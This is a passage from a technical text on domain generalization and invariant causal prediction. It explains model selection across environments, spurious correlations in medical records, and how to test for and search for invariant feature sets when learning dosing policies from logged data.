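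*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways of choosing a model and states what each assumes. The ordinary way assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments. The second holds out each training environment in turn, trains on the rest and averages the held-out accuracies. It assumes that training and test environments are random draws from the same population. The third chooses the model using data from the test environment itself. The paper calls this an oracle and does not accept it as a valid benchmark, because those data would not be available in a real application.

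Holding out a whole environment reveals a reversal only if the training environments already differ in sign. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% of the time in the other. A model trained on the first and validated on the second still does better by using colour than by using the digit, which is right 75% of the time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that the accuracy of pooled training, averaged over the three possible test environments, was 52.0% with ordinary validation, 34.2% with held-out environments and 58.5% with the oracle. They conclude that a method for learning across environments is incomplete until it specifies how to choose among the models it produces.

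Better model selection cannot fully correct for training on pooled data. When Salaudeen and Koyejo used data from the reversed environment to choose among pooled models, accuracy there rose from 10.0% to 26.5%, still well below guessing. Most of the candidates relied on colour, so there were few better models to choose from.

Validation on familiar data works well when models that are more accurate on that data are also more accurate elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that label noise can reverse this relationship. Models trained on coloured digits were tested on digits with clean labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Accuracy on the two kinds of data rose together when the training labels had little noise, but with more noise, the models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on the new data. The same reversal happened with satellite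 images, but only if training continued until the models fitted the noisy labels perfectly. The relationship stayed positive when training stopped earlier.

Some researchers therefore select models by a criterion other than accuracy. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) proposes one. On Colored MNIST, selecting by it consistently gave better models than ordinary validation did.

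### Reversals added to medical records

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, measured the loss in performance using the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States, about 11% of whom died in hospital. They trained models on patients from three regions to predict death from data on the first 48 hours of the stay, then tested them on patients from a fourth region, the South. They scored each model by the probability that it gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance.

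Pooled training scored 0.88 on the original records. The researchers then added an artificial yes-or-no feature that copied the outcome, with errors in 0%, 10% and 20% of cases in the three training regions and in 90% of cases in the South. The score fell to 0.31, much worse than chance, even though the model still had all the original measurements. When the error rates in training were 40%, 50% and 60%, the score was 0.87. The feature was then positively correlated with the outcome in one training region, uncorrelated in another and negatively correlated in the third, so it did little to help predict the outcome in the pooled data.

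Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing models on a separate group of patients, for whom the artificial feature was wrong half the time. In the case with the lowest training error rates, this raised the score of pooled training from 0.31 to 0.68. The gain was much larger than that from oracle selection on Colored MNIST, but the model still scored far below the 0.88 it had reached without the feature. This way of choosing models also required data from an environment partway between training and test, which the researchers could create because they knew what would change.

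Without the artificial feature, moving the model to the South did no measurable harm. It scored slightly higher there than a model trained only on southern patients, which scored 0.85. In contrast, a model trained on American chest X-rays to detect pneumonia scored 0.72 at a hospital outside the United States, compared with 0.84 for a model trained at that hospital. This substantial loss could have come from differences in equipment or patients, without any correlation changing sign.

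The warfarin study by Saengkyongam and colleagues tests policies instead of predictions. The researchers sorted about 5,700 patients from 21 research groups into four environments, then trained on three environments at a time and tested on the fourth. On the original data, policies that ignored the environments did about as well as policies restricted to apparently invariant features. The researchers then replaced two genetic measurements with an artificial feature whose relation to those genes differed between environments. After this change, the policies that ignored the environments earned less reward in most of the test environments.

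## Invariant feature sets and what they guarantee

In the dosing model, the policy that ignored bilirubin was the safe one, but we could tell only because we knew the equations. An analyst who has only records needs a criterion for deciding which features a policy may use. Saengkyongam and colleagues propose one that grew out of a method for finding the causes of an outcome.

### Invariant causal prediction

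Suppose an outcome Y is a function of its direct causes and independent noise, and environments may change anything except this function and the distribution of the noise. The distribution of Y given all of its direct causes is then the same in every environment. The distribution of Y given only some of them usually differs between environments, because the omitted causes may be more common in one environment than in another.

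*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this property into a method called invariant causal prediction. The method tests whether the distribution of Y given each subset of the observed variables, including the empty one, is the same in all environments. It then reports the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

If the test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every reported variable is a direct cause. This is because the full set of direct causes is one of the subsets tested, and if it passes, the intersection of all passing subsets cannot contain any other variable. An error can occur only if the test rejects that set, so testing thousands of other subsets does not make errors more likely.

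One of their data sets records the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. The activity of gene YMR321C varies more in the altered strains than in the ordinary samples, so the empty set fails the invariance test. The difference is no longer significant among samples in which another gene, YPL273W, has the same activity. The set containing only YPL273W therefore passes, which makes that gene a candidate cause.

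The guarantee limits how often the method includes a feature that isn't a cause, but not how often it misses a true cause. With a single environment, for example, there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the method reports no causes. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 different set-ups. Their method kept the rate of false inclusions to 5%, while the rates of the alternatives reached 40% or more. But it was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 set-ups, while a method that exploits non-normal noise was best in 54.

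The intersection of the invariant sets can be empty even with unlimited data. Suppose hospitals differ in the average age of their patients, age affects fitness, and fitness affects the outcome, with no other links. Fitness alone is an invariant set. So is age alone, because the hospital influences fitness only through age. These two sets share no features, so the method selects no features.

*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) traces this problem to environments that act on too few variables. It shows that, with perfect tests and no hidden confounders, the method finds a direct cause of Y only if the environment acts on that cause directly or the cause directly affects another ancestor of Y on which the environment acts. An ancestor of Y is a variable from which a chain of arrows leads to Y. Fitness meets neither condition in the example.

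An alternative is to take the union of all minimal invariant sets, which are those that stop being invariant if any member is removed. In the example, this gives age and fitness. The union contains only ancestors of Y. It is also invariant unless the environment acts on Y directly, which isn't guaranteed for the intersection.

Taking the intersection of invariant sets can discard features that are useful to a policy. If every hospital in the dosing model had the same average fitness, the empty set and {X2} would both be invariant, and their intersection would be empty. With β1 = 1, β2 = −1 and α_e = 0, a policy without features gives a reward of 0, while one that uses fitness gives 0.80. The aim in policy learning is therefore to find the invariant set that gives the highest reward, whether or not its members are causes.

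### The criterion for policies

Policies add a complication, because the action itself depends on features. If a policy uses bilirubin, the hospital can influence the reward through bilirubin and the dose. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore draw a separate graph for each candidate set S. This graph, 𝒢^S, contains all the arrows of the causal model, except that only the features in S have arrows into the action A. The set S is invariant if it d-separates the reward from the environment in that graph:

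R ⊥ e | X^S in 𝒢^S.

When the features in S d-separate reward from the environment, then for any policy that uses only S, the distribution of reward given those features is the same in every environment. Inferring d-separation from this stability requires a form of faithfulness.

Two features give four candidate sets. The table lists the paths from e to R that each set leaves open in the dosing model.

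| Feature set S | Open paths from e to R | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| empty | e → X2 → R | no |
| {X1} | e → X2 → R and e → X1 ← U → R | no |
| {X2} | none | yes |
| {X1, X2} | e → X1 ← U → R | no |

The empty set fails because hospitals with fitter patients have different average rewards even if everyone receives the same dose.

The equations confirm that conditioning on fitness alone is enough for invariance. Among patients with fitness x on the reduced dose, the reward is normal with mean β1x and variance 2 in every hospital, whatever γ_e and α_e are. If we also condition on bilirubin, the mean depends on γ_e.

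This result depends on removing the arrow from X1 to A. Under a policy that uses both features, the path e → X1 → A → R is open given fitness, so the reward given fitness can differ between hospitals even though {X2} is an invariant set. Logs often come from such a policy, so a test must correct for this.

### When a confounded feature can stay

The simpler rule of excluding every feature that shares a hidden cause with the reward would exclude too much. Saengkyongam and colleagues give a larger graph in which U also affects a third feature, X3. The environment acts on X1 and X2 but not on X3. In this graph, {X2} and {X2, X3} are invariant, and no set that contains X1 is.

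In the dosing problem, X3 could be a rough measurement of enzyme activity that one central laboratory makes for all the hospitals, so that X3 := U + ε_3 everywhere. Like bilirubin, X3 has no effect on the outcome and predicts it only through the enzyme. But the expected value of U given a reading of x is x/2 in every hospital, so a policy that relies on X3 in one hospital can rely on it in the others.

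With β1 = 1, β2 = −1, α_e = 0 and noise of variance one, adding the laboratory's measurement to a policy that uses fitness alone raises its reward from 0.80 to 0.98. Adding bilirubin instead gives the same gain in the training hospital, but only the policy that uses the laboratory's measurement still earns 0.98 when γ_e is −1.

### Features that no invariant set can contain

Some features cannot belong to any invariant set, whichever other features it includes. Saengkyongam and colleagues call a feature strongly non-d-invariant if, for every set S, conditioning on S and that feature leaves a path open between the environment and the reward in 𝒢^S. Bilirubin is one such feature. Conditioning on it opens a path that contains no other observed variable, so adding features to the set cannot block that path.

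They also give a rule for finding these features in a known graph, which holds if some invariant set exists and every hidden variable directly affects the reward. The rule starts with each feature that the environment directly affects and that shares a hidden cause with the reward. It then adds everything those features affect. For example, if a nurse grades jaundice by the yellowness of the skin, the grade is an effect of bilirubin. Conditioning on the grade gives partial information about bilirubin, which is enough to open the path, so removing the blood test but keeping the nurse's grade does not solve the problem.

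Under the same two conditions, all the remaining features together form an invariant set that contains every other invariant set. Saengkyongam and colleagues relate this set to the stable blanket, which *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) defines for prediction as the set of variables that generalises across environments with the smallest mean squared error. In the graph with three features, the largest invariant set is {X2, X3}.

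### Why pooling works when the features explain every shift

None of this is necessary when pooling already solves the worst-case problem, which it does if the observed features account for all of the environment's influence on the reward. This is always true when there are no hidden variables.

The proof by Saengkyongam and colleagues uses Q(x, a), the expected reward of action a in cases with features x. When the features are invariant, Q is the same function in all environments, so picking the action with the highest Q(x, a) for each x is best in every environment, however common each type of case is. Records from a single environment would be enough to learn this policy, although more records make the estimate of Q more accurate.

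The result also holds approximately when Q is estimated with error. If the estimate is never off by more than c, it may be up to c too high for the action the learned policy picks and up to c too low for the best action, so the policy loses at most 2c in any environment.

The proofs also assume that every combination of features can occur in every environment. If the training hospitals had no patients over 80, their records would not determine the right dose for an 85-year-old in a new hospital, and the learner would have to extrapolate.

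Hidden variables don't undermine this argument if they don't connect the environment to the reward. An unrecorded infection that occurs at random and equally often in every environment makes individual rewards less predictable but leaves Q unchanged. The same is true of the hidden enzyme if the only features are fitness and the central laboratory's measurement.

### What the best invariant policy guarantees

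When pooling fails, the same reasoning still works for a smaller set of features S, provided S is invariant. The expected reward of each action given the features in S is then the same in every environment, and so is the best action for each value of those features. Therefore, among policies that use only S, the one that is best in the training environments is best in all environments.

Comparing policies based on different invariant sets is harder, because a set that is more useful in training might be less useful elsewhere. Here Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that every hidden variable directly affects the reward, which means there is a largest invariant set, as described above. A policy can always ignore a feature, so the best policy based on the largest set is at least as good in every environment as the best policy based on any smaller set.

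Let π* be the invariant policy with the highest total value in the training environments. The main theorem makes two claims about π*. The first is that in every environment, π* earns at least as much as always choosing the same action, even if someone picks that action with full knowledge of the environment. This claim requires only the basic model and an invariant set. It holds because π* chooses the best action separately for each value of its features, and the average of these maxima cannot be lower than the maximum of the averages.

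In the dosing model with β1 = 1 and β2 = −1, when average fitness is 1, giving everyone the reduced dose earns 1.00 and choosing the dose by fitness earns 1.17. Unlike the fitness policy, the policy that uses bilirubin is not guaranteed to do at least as well as a fixed dose. When average fitness is 0, either fixed dose earns 0, but the bilirubin policy earns −0.35 in a hospital with γ_e = −4.

A policy that always chooses the same action is a weak baseline, however. The theorem's other claim is that no policy, including those that use unstable features, has a higher worst-case value than π*. This claim requires that every hidden variable affect the reward, as well as an assumption about which environments are possible.

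That assumption requires every environment e to have a confounding-removing counterpart f. In f, the observed features have the same distribution as in e, but the strongly non-invariant features carry no information about the hidden causes. In the dosing model, the counterpart of a hospital with γ_e = 1 has the same spread of bilirubin readings, but the readings are unrelated to the enzyme. Setting γ_e to 0 removes the enzyme's effect but lowers the variance of bilirubin from 2 to 1, so other causes of high bilirubin must vary more to make up the difference.

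The proof compares any rival policy in f with π* in e:

1. The features have the same distribution in e and f, so the rival policy chooses the same actions equally often in both.
2. In f, the unstable features say nothing about the hidden causes, so the expected reward of an action depends only on the features in the largest invariant set. The rival therefore cannot earn more in f than π* does.
3. The features that π* uses have the same distribution in e and f, and so does the reward given those features. Its value is therefore the same in both.

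So for every environment e, there is an environment where the rival earns no more than π* earns in e. When e is the environment where π* does worst, this means the rival's worst-case value is no higher than that of π*.

In the numerical example, the policy trained at γ_e = 1 earns 0.98 in its own hospital but only 0.65 in the counterpart that removes the confounding, while the policy that uses only fitness earns 0.80 in both.

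The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the only possible hospitals have γ_e = 1 and γ_e = −1, so that none removes the confounding. The features have the same distribution in both, and bilirubin's contribution to the expected reward of a dose in one hospital is the negative of its contribution in the other. Averaged over the two hospitals, any policy earns what it would earn if bilirubin were uninformative, which is at most 0.80, so it earns no more than 0.80 in at least one of them. The two-feature policy earns 0.98 and 0.33, averaging 0.65. In this model, an exact reversal justifies excluding bilirubin just as well as a hospital where bilirubin is uninformative would.

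### What fails without each assumption

If neither kind of hospital is possible, the worst-case result can be false. For example, if γ_e always lies between 0.5 and 2, the policy trained at γ_e = 1 earns at least 0.87 in every hospital, so excluding bilirubin lowers the worst-case value to 0.80. Records from existing hospitals cannot establish the theorem's assumption, because it concerns hospitals that may not exist yet. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that the assumption holds if the possible environments include arbitrary interventions on every feature that the environment affects. Whether such a cautious view of what could happen is reasonable depends on the application.

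The assumption that every hidden variable affects the reward rules out cases with no largest invariant set. An unrecorded change of laboratory equipment, for example, would violate the assumption if it shifted several blood tests without affecting any patient's health. Saengkyongam and colleagues construct a graph with four features and two such hidden variables, in which {X1, X4} and {X2, X3} are both invariant but no set of three or more features is. In that graph, the pair that gives the higher reward in training may give the lower reward in a new environment.

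That graph also contains no strongly non-invariant features, so the requirement for confounding-removing environments is trivially met, even if only one environment is possible. With a single environment, a policy that uses all four features may well be better than any invariant policy. The worst-case claim therefore fails, but the comparison with a fixed action still holds.

A more basic problem is that no invariant set exists if the environment affects the hidden cause itself. Suppose carriers of the enzyme variant are more common in some hospitals, so that U has mean μ_e instead of 0. The path e → U → R is then open, and no observed feature lies on it. With β1 = 1 and β2 = −1, a patient with fitness −0.5 should get the full dose where μ_e = 0 and the reduced dose where μ_e = 1, so fitness alone is no longer enough to choose the dose reliably.

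There is also no invariant set when a feature depends on both the environment and an unrecorded cause of the reward, and also affects the reward directly. Body weight, for example, may depend on the hospital's local population and on an unrecorded illness, and may itself affect the reward. If the policy ignores weight, the hospital influences the reward through it. If the policy uses weight, conditioning on it connects the hospital to the illness, and through the illness to the reward.

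Peters and colleagues partly solve the problem with body weight, for linear models in which the hidden variable has the same distribution everywhere. Suppose the outcome equals weight plus the effect of the illness plus noise. Subtracting weight from the outcome leaves a remainder with the same distribution in every hospital, even though the outcome's distribution given weight varies. An analyst can therefore find the causal effect of weight by searching for coefficients that make the remainder stable. But a policy observes a patient's weight rather than setting it, so it needs the expected outcome given weight, which still differs between hospitals.

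When no set passes the tests, the algorithm of Saengkyongam and colleagues returns no policy. A hospital must still choose a dose, so it may have to use a fixed one or collect more information. In some of these cases it can instead use a weaker criterion, which requires only that the difference between the actions' expected rewards be the same in every environment.

All these results also assume that the reward equation is the same in every environment. If one hospital treats side effects better than another and nobody records this, the environment affects the reward directly and no feature set is invariant.

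### Invariant sets and direct causes

The central laboratory's measurement belongs to an invariant set although it has no effect on the outcome. Sets like this exist even without hidden variables, as Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows by describing exactly which sets are invariant. They are the sets that contain all the direct causes of the outcome and none of its descendants, which are the variables it affects directly or through others. The set of direct causes is the only minimal one. The result rests on three conditions:

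- Modularity: no environment changes the mechanism that produces the outcome from its direct causes.
- Descendant activation: for every set that contains a descendant of the outcome, the distribution of the outcome given that set differs between at least two environments.
- Parent activation: the same is true of every set that lacks a direct cause.

Modularity makes the set of direct causes invariant. Once we know their values, only the outcome's own noise remains uncertain, and variables that the outcome does not affect carry no information about that noise. Adding such variables to the set therefore leaves the outcome's conditional distribution unchanged, so the larger set is also invariant. The other two conditions exclude all remaining sets, but this is close to assuming the conclusion, since Patel does not derive them from simpler facts about the graph. Separating them is useful because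 they can fail independently, and each failure lets in a different kind of set.

The earlier example with age and fitness violates parent activation because age alone is an invariant set that omits the direct cause. An example from Peters and colleagues violates it through exact cancellation. The outcome is A + B + noise, where A is itself noise and B is −A + N, with N a separate noise term that has the same distribution as A. In the original system, A cancels out and the outcome is N + noise. Fixing A at 0 also gives N + noise, and fixing B at 0 gives A + noise, which has the same distribution. The outcome therefore has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set is invariant even though A and B are both direct causes.

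Patel checked the description in simulations with eight variables, three of them direct causes. With 1,000 observations, the test accepted the set of direct causes in all eight random models, as well as every set that added to it one variable the outcome did not affect. It rejected every proper subset of the direct causes and every descendant on its own. In another experiment, the outcome levelled off at extreme values, so a large shift in one cause hid the influence of the others. Parent activation then failed, and the intersection of the accepted sets was usually close to empty.

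Patel's result does not apply to the dosing problem because it assumes independent noise terms and no hidden confounders. In the dosing problem, fitness is the only observed feature that directly affects the reward, and bilirubin is not an effect of the reward. By Patel's description, {X1, X2} would be invariant, but the hidden enzyme makes the set unstable. A rule such as "keep everything that is not an effect of the outcome" would therefore admit bilirubin, the feature that causes the harm.

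If there are no hidden confounders, the description agrees with the result on pooling. A policy's features come before the reward, so they cannot be effects of it. When the features include every direct cause of the reward other than the action, the full set of features is invariant, and a policy can use all of them.

With hidden confounders, intersecting the accepted sets still gives some causal information, though less than without them. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that if an invariant set exists, the intersection contains only ancestors of the reward, with probability at least 95% in large samples for a test at the 5% level. Their proof uses the fact that if a set is invariant, so is its subset of ancestors of the reward.

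On the original warfarin records, the intersection was empty, which can happen when features are strongly correlated. The analysis still indicates that at least one of two features, the patient's recorded race or the gene VKORC1, is an ancestor of the reward, but it does not determine which.

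## Testing and searching for invariant feature sets in logged data

The definition of an invariant set refers to a causal graph and to a policy that uses only the features in the set. An analyst with a log of past decisions usually has no causal graph and no data from such a policy, since the doctors who chose the doses probably looked at every measurement they had. Saengkyongam and colleagues developed a test that works on such logs, as long as the initial policy sometimes tries each action. They also developed a search that uses the test to find a policy.

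### How the initial policy makes a stable feature look unstable

In the dosing model, {X2} is the only invariant set, but a direct comparison of logs can hide this if the doctors used bilirubin to choose doses. Suppose that in two hospitals, one with γ_e = 1 and the other with γ_e = −1, doctors gave the reduced dose to 80% of the patients with above-average bilirubin and to 20% of the rest. As before, let β1 = 1, β2 = −1 and α_e = 0. Among patients of any given fitness, the average reward is then 0.34 in the first hospital and −0.34 in the second. An analyst who compared the two logs directly would wrongly conclude that fitness is not invariant either.

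Fitness affects the reward in the same way in both hospitals. The averages differ because, under their rule, the doctors tend to give patients with a weak enzyme the reduced dose in the first hospital and the full dose in the second. In the graph, this is the path e → X1 → A → R, which stays open when the analyst conditions on fitness alone.

Analysing each dose separately does not solve the problem. The dose carries information about the bilirubin reading because the doctors' choice depended on it, so conditioning on the dose partly opens the path e → X1 ← U → R, just as conditioning on the nurse's jaundice grade would. Among patients with fitness x who received the reduced dose, the average reward is x + 0.34 in the first hospital and x − 0.34 in the second.

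### Drawing a sample that follows another policy

The remedy is to make the log resemble one that a different policy would have produced. To test a set S, the analyst picks a test policy π^S that uses only the features in S, and gives each record the weight

π^S(a | x) / π⁰(a | x).

If the test policy for {X2} is a coin toss, a patient who received the dose the doctors favoured has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a patient who received the other dose has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Out of 100 patients with high bilirubin, the 80 on the reduced dose and the 20 on the full dose then have the same total weight. In the weighted data, the dose no longer depends on bilirubin, and the average reward at any fitness is 0 in both hospitals.

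The same ratio appeared earlier as a way to estimate the value of a new policy, where it multiplies each reward in an average. Tests of invariance often use statistics that are not averages, such as ranks, so there is nothing for the weights to multiply. Saengkyongam and colleagues instead use the weights to draw a smaller sample from the log, a method from an earlier paper of theirs. The whole test has five steps:

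1. Choose a test policy that uses only the features in S.
2. Calculate the weight of every record.
3. In each environment, draw m different records, so that the probability of drawing a particular group of records is proportional to the product of their weights.
4. Pool the new samples from all environments and fit a regression that predicts the reward from the features in S.
5. Check whether the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted rewards, have the same distribution in every environment.

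The new sample has to be much smaller than the log. Only 20 of the 100 patients with high bilirubin received the full dose, so a sample with equal numbers on each dose can include at most 40 of them. A sample as large as the log would be identical to the log, whatever the weights.

The theoretical guarantee is even stricter, requiring the sample size m to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of records. In the long run, a log 100 times as long therefore allows a sample less than 10 times as long. The average squared weight must also be finite, which rules out test policies that often choose actions the initial policy almost never chose. Under these conditions, if the test in the last step wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time in large samples, so does the whole procedure. The guarantee also holds when the analyst must estimate the initial policy from the log.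 For real logs, the researchers choose m with a goodness-of-fit heuristic.

### Comparing residuals between environments

For {X2}, the regression estimates the expected reward at each level of fitness under the test policy, and a patient's residual is how much better or worse that patient did than that estimate. If the set is invariant, the residuals follow the same distribution in every hospital. If the analyst instead tests the empty set with a policy that gives everyone the reduced dose, the regression is a single overall average, and a hospital with fitter patients has higher residuals than the others.

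Saengkyongam and colleagues compare the residuals with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which replaces each residual by its rank among all N residuals. If environment e contributes n_e residuals with an average rank of r̄_e, the test statistic is

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ n_e (r̄_e − (N + 1)/2)².

The sum runs over the environments, and (N + 1)/2 is the average of all ranks. H is therefore large when residuals in some environments tend to be higher than in others. With two hospitals and reasonably large samples, the test rejects invariance at the 5% level when H exceeds 3.84.

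Ranks make the test insensitive to a few extreme outcomes, but it detects only differences in the typical size of the residuals, while invariance requires their whole distribution to be the same across environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues mention adding a kernel test, which can also detect differences in spread or shape. Using two tests on the same set requires a stricter threshold for each, because either might reject by chance.

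### Choosing the test policy

An invariant set S must give a stable distribution of reward under every policy that uses only the features in S. There are infinitely many such policies, but in theory testing one is enough. If the distribution is stable under one policy on S, faithfulness implies that S d-separates the reward from the environment in the graph 𝒢^S. That graph is the same for every policy on S, so the distribution is stable under all of them.

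The argument concerns the true distributions, but a test that compares only residuals can miss a difference under one policy and find it easily under another. In the two hospitals with γ_e = 1 and γ_e = −1, consider the set {X1, X2} and a test policy that gives everyone the reduced dose. With equal numbers from each hospital, the pooled slope for bilirubin is 0, so each patient's residual is U + ε_R. Because this has the same distribution in both hospitals, comparing residuals cannot tell them apart, even though the correlation is reversed. In the first hospital, the residuals are too high for patients with high bilirubin and too low for those with low bilirubin. The opposite is true in the second, and the errors cancel within each hospital.

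Suppose the test policy now gives the reduced dose when bilirubin is above average and the full dose otherwise. This rule suits most patients' enzymes in the first hospital, where the average residual is +0.56, but is wrong for most patients in the second, where the average is −0.56. When a test policy acts on the suspicious feature, a change in that feature's slope between environments becomes a change in the average residual, which the Kruskal-Wallis test can detect.

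Saengkyongam and colleagues automate this choice. They consider test policies in which the probability of action a is proportional to exp(θ_a · x), where x is the vector of features in S and θ_a has one adjustable number per feature. They search for the θ that gives the lowest expected p-value, which is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the set were invariant. At each step, they draw a new sample from the log, calculate its p-value, and adjust θ to make samples with high p-values less likely.

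An analyst who searches for a low p-value will often find one by chance. For an invariant set, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so testing 20 policies on independent data would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore split the log in two, choose the test policy on one half, and run the test on the other. This leaves only half the records for the test.

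They also suggest a less demanding option: testing each action separately with a policy that always chooses it, using a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. This prevents differences from cancelling between actions, but they can still cancel between patients with high and low readings, as in the example where everyone receives the reduced dose. Comparing the two hospitals' fitted slopes as well as the residuals would avoid this.

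### How much data the test needs

Unlike holding out one training environment at a time, the test does not require a reversal in any of the training environments. If bilirubin's correlation with the reward differs between hospitals only in strength, {X1, X2} is already not invariant, and the test can detect this in a large enough log before anyone encounters a hospital where the correlation has the opposite sign.

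But detecting small differences requires many records. With the test policy that follows bilirubin, an analyst comparing hospitals with γ_e = 1 and γ_e = −1 needs just over 20 patients from each to have an 80% chance of rejecting {X1, X2} at the 5% level. If the hospitals have γ_e = 1 and γ_e = 0.5, the slopes are 0.5 and 0.4, and the analyst needs about 3,000 patients from each for the same chance. These are the sizes of the samples drawn in the third step, so the logs would have to be much longer.

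Comparing averages cannot detect some differences between hospitals, however large the sample. Hospitals with γ_e = 2 and γ_e = 0.5 have the same slope, so their average residuals agree under every test policy. But the variance of their residuals on the reduced dose differs, at 1.2 and 1.8 respectively. A kernel test could use this difference to reject the set, which would be useful as the only warning that the link between enzyme and bilirubin is not fixed.

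If γ_e is the same in all training hospitals, no test can reject {X1, X2}. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore assume that any set that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all the others. In practice, the training environments must vary enough to disturb every unstable feature.

They checked the test in the three-action simulation described earlier. The initial policy used both features, and an action whose predicted reward was 2 units higher was about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. They generated logs of 1,000, 3,000, 9,000, 27,000 and 81,000 observations in total and repeated the experiment 500 times. The test accepted {X2} in a high proportion of runs at these sample sizes. It accepted the empty set, {X1} and {X1, X2} less often as the logs grew, and it detected instability more reliably when the same number of observations came from more training environments.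 They also ran the test with the true expected reward in place of the fitted regression, and the results suggested that it wrongly rejected the invariant set no more often than intended.

When the log is short, the test accepts many feature sets that are not invariant, so acceptance is weak evidence that a feature is safe.

### From accepted sets to a policy

The complete algorithm applies the test to every subset of the features. For each subset that passes, it estimates the expected reward of each action given the features in S by fitting a function f that minimises

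Σ (f(a, x^S) − r)² / π⁰(a | x),

where the sum runs over the records, x^S is the part of x that belongs to S, and each environment has the same total influence. Dividing by π⁰ gives more weight to actions that the initial policy rarely chose, so the fit is the one that a randomised trial would have produced on average. For each value of the features, the policy then takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true function as the logs grow, provided that the function is of the assumed form and that the initial policy gave every action at least some fixed minimum probability.

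The algorithm also estimates the reward each of these policies would earn in the training environments and returns the policy with the highest estimate. If no subset passes, an analyst may still be able to use the tests for effect-invariance that Saengkyongam and colleagues developed later.

The last step makes wrong acceptances more dangerous than wrong rejections. Wrongly rejecting {X2} may leave the hospital without a policy, but if the test wrongly accepts {X1, X2}, the algorithm will choose it, because its predicted reward in a hospital with γ_e = 1 is 0.98, against 0.80 for fitness alone. An unstable feature that looks useless in training does little harm if it passes the test, but the features that look most useful are the ones that win the final comparison. If the log is too short to reject any set, the algorithm returns the policy that ordinary pooling favours. A 5% threshold limits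 only wrong rejections, so an analyst who worries more about harmful features might prefer a higher threshold, such as 20%, which rejects more sets, both invariant and non-invariant.

When researchers intersect the accepted sets to find ancestors of the reward, wrongly accepting a set can remove features from the intersection but cannot add any. In the dosing model, a long enough log leaves only {X2} accepted, which identifies fitness as a cause of the reward. If the test also accepts {X1} or the empty set, the intersection is empty and no cause is identified. A weak test therefore makes causal conclusions less informative, and it also makes policies less safe.

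### Too many subsets

A set of 10 features has 1,024 subsets, which a computer can test quickly. A set of 20 has about a million, and a set of 30 about a billion. Each subset needs its own sampling, regression and perhaps a search for a test policy.

Discarding features that do not help to predict the reward before testing begins reduces the number of feature sets to test. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest doing this with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. With unlimited data, this does not change the result if the best invariant set lies within the reward's Markov blanket, the smallest group of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the reward. However, the regression has to let a feature's effect differ between actions. With β1 = 1, β2 = −1 and doses assigned by coin toss, fitness has the same problem as bilirubin had earlier.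 Its overall correlation with the reward is zero, so a screen based on that correlation alone would discard the one feature that the policy needs.

A greedy search instead starts with the empty set and adds or removes one feature at a time. If any neighbouring sets pass the test, the search moves to the passing set with the highest estimated reward. If none pass, it moves to the one with the highest p-value. With 30 features, each step involves only 30 tests. But the search can miss the best set, for instance when that set is reachable only through sets that look worse than the alternatives.

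No fast method is likely to avoid this weakness in every case. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, study a simple version of the problem for linear prediction with two environments. The analyst knows the exact covariances of the features with each other and with the outcome in both environments. Gu and colleagues prove that it is still NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of features has the same best linear predictor in both, with coefficients that are not all zero. Checking a proposed set takes only two regressions.

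This means that an algorithm that always answered the question in time bounded by a fixed power of the number of features would also give fast solutions to thousands of well-known hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. The proof uses one of these problems, 3SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The proof constructs a pair of environments from any instance of 3SAT, and these environments have a suitable set of features exactly when the conditions have a solution.

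Finding an invariant feature set is hard even when the analyst knows the covariances exactly, so more data would not help. It stays hard when the environments differ enough to determine the right set. Gu and colleagues contrast this with ordinary regression, where finding the best small set of predictors is also hard, but the Lasso predicts nearly as well in reasonable time under mild conditions. For invariant prediction, they show that no fast algorithm can find even a reasonably accurate predictor in the worst case if, as is commonly believed, NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms.

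The result concerns the hardest possible cases, and a hospital's data may be much easier. Gu and colleagues therefore offer a method that is fast when the features have a favourable structure. It chooses the coefficients b_j of a linear predictor to minimise

average squared error over all environments + λ Σ w_j |b_j|.

The weight w_j is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when the predictor includes feature j. In a log from hospitals with γ_e = 1 and γ_e = −1, bilirubin would have a large weight and fitness a small one. A second setting, k, controls how much computation is used to calculate the weights. The method is fast when k is small, but then it finds the invariant predictor only under additional conditions. If k equals the number of features, the method needs no more assumptions than earlier methods that search exhaustively, but it is no longer fast.

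When λ is 0, the method is ordinary pooled regression. When λ is large and the conditions hold, it gives the invariant predictor. Values in between give predictors that still partly use unstable features. A policy could use such a predictor to estimate the reward for each action, but the method does not correct for the initial policy, so the analyst would first have to resample the log or weight its records.

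### Bayesian and diffusion-based selection

Two methods from 2026 assign a probability to each feature instead of accepting or rejecting each set of features. Both are designed for prediction, so applying them to logged decisions requires a correction.

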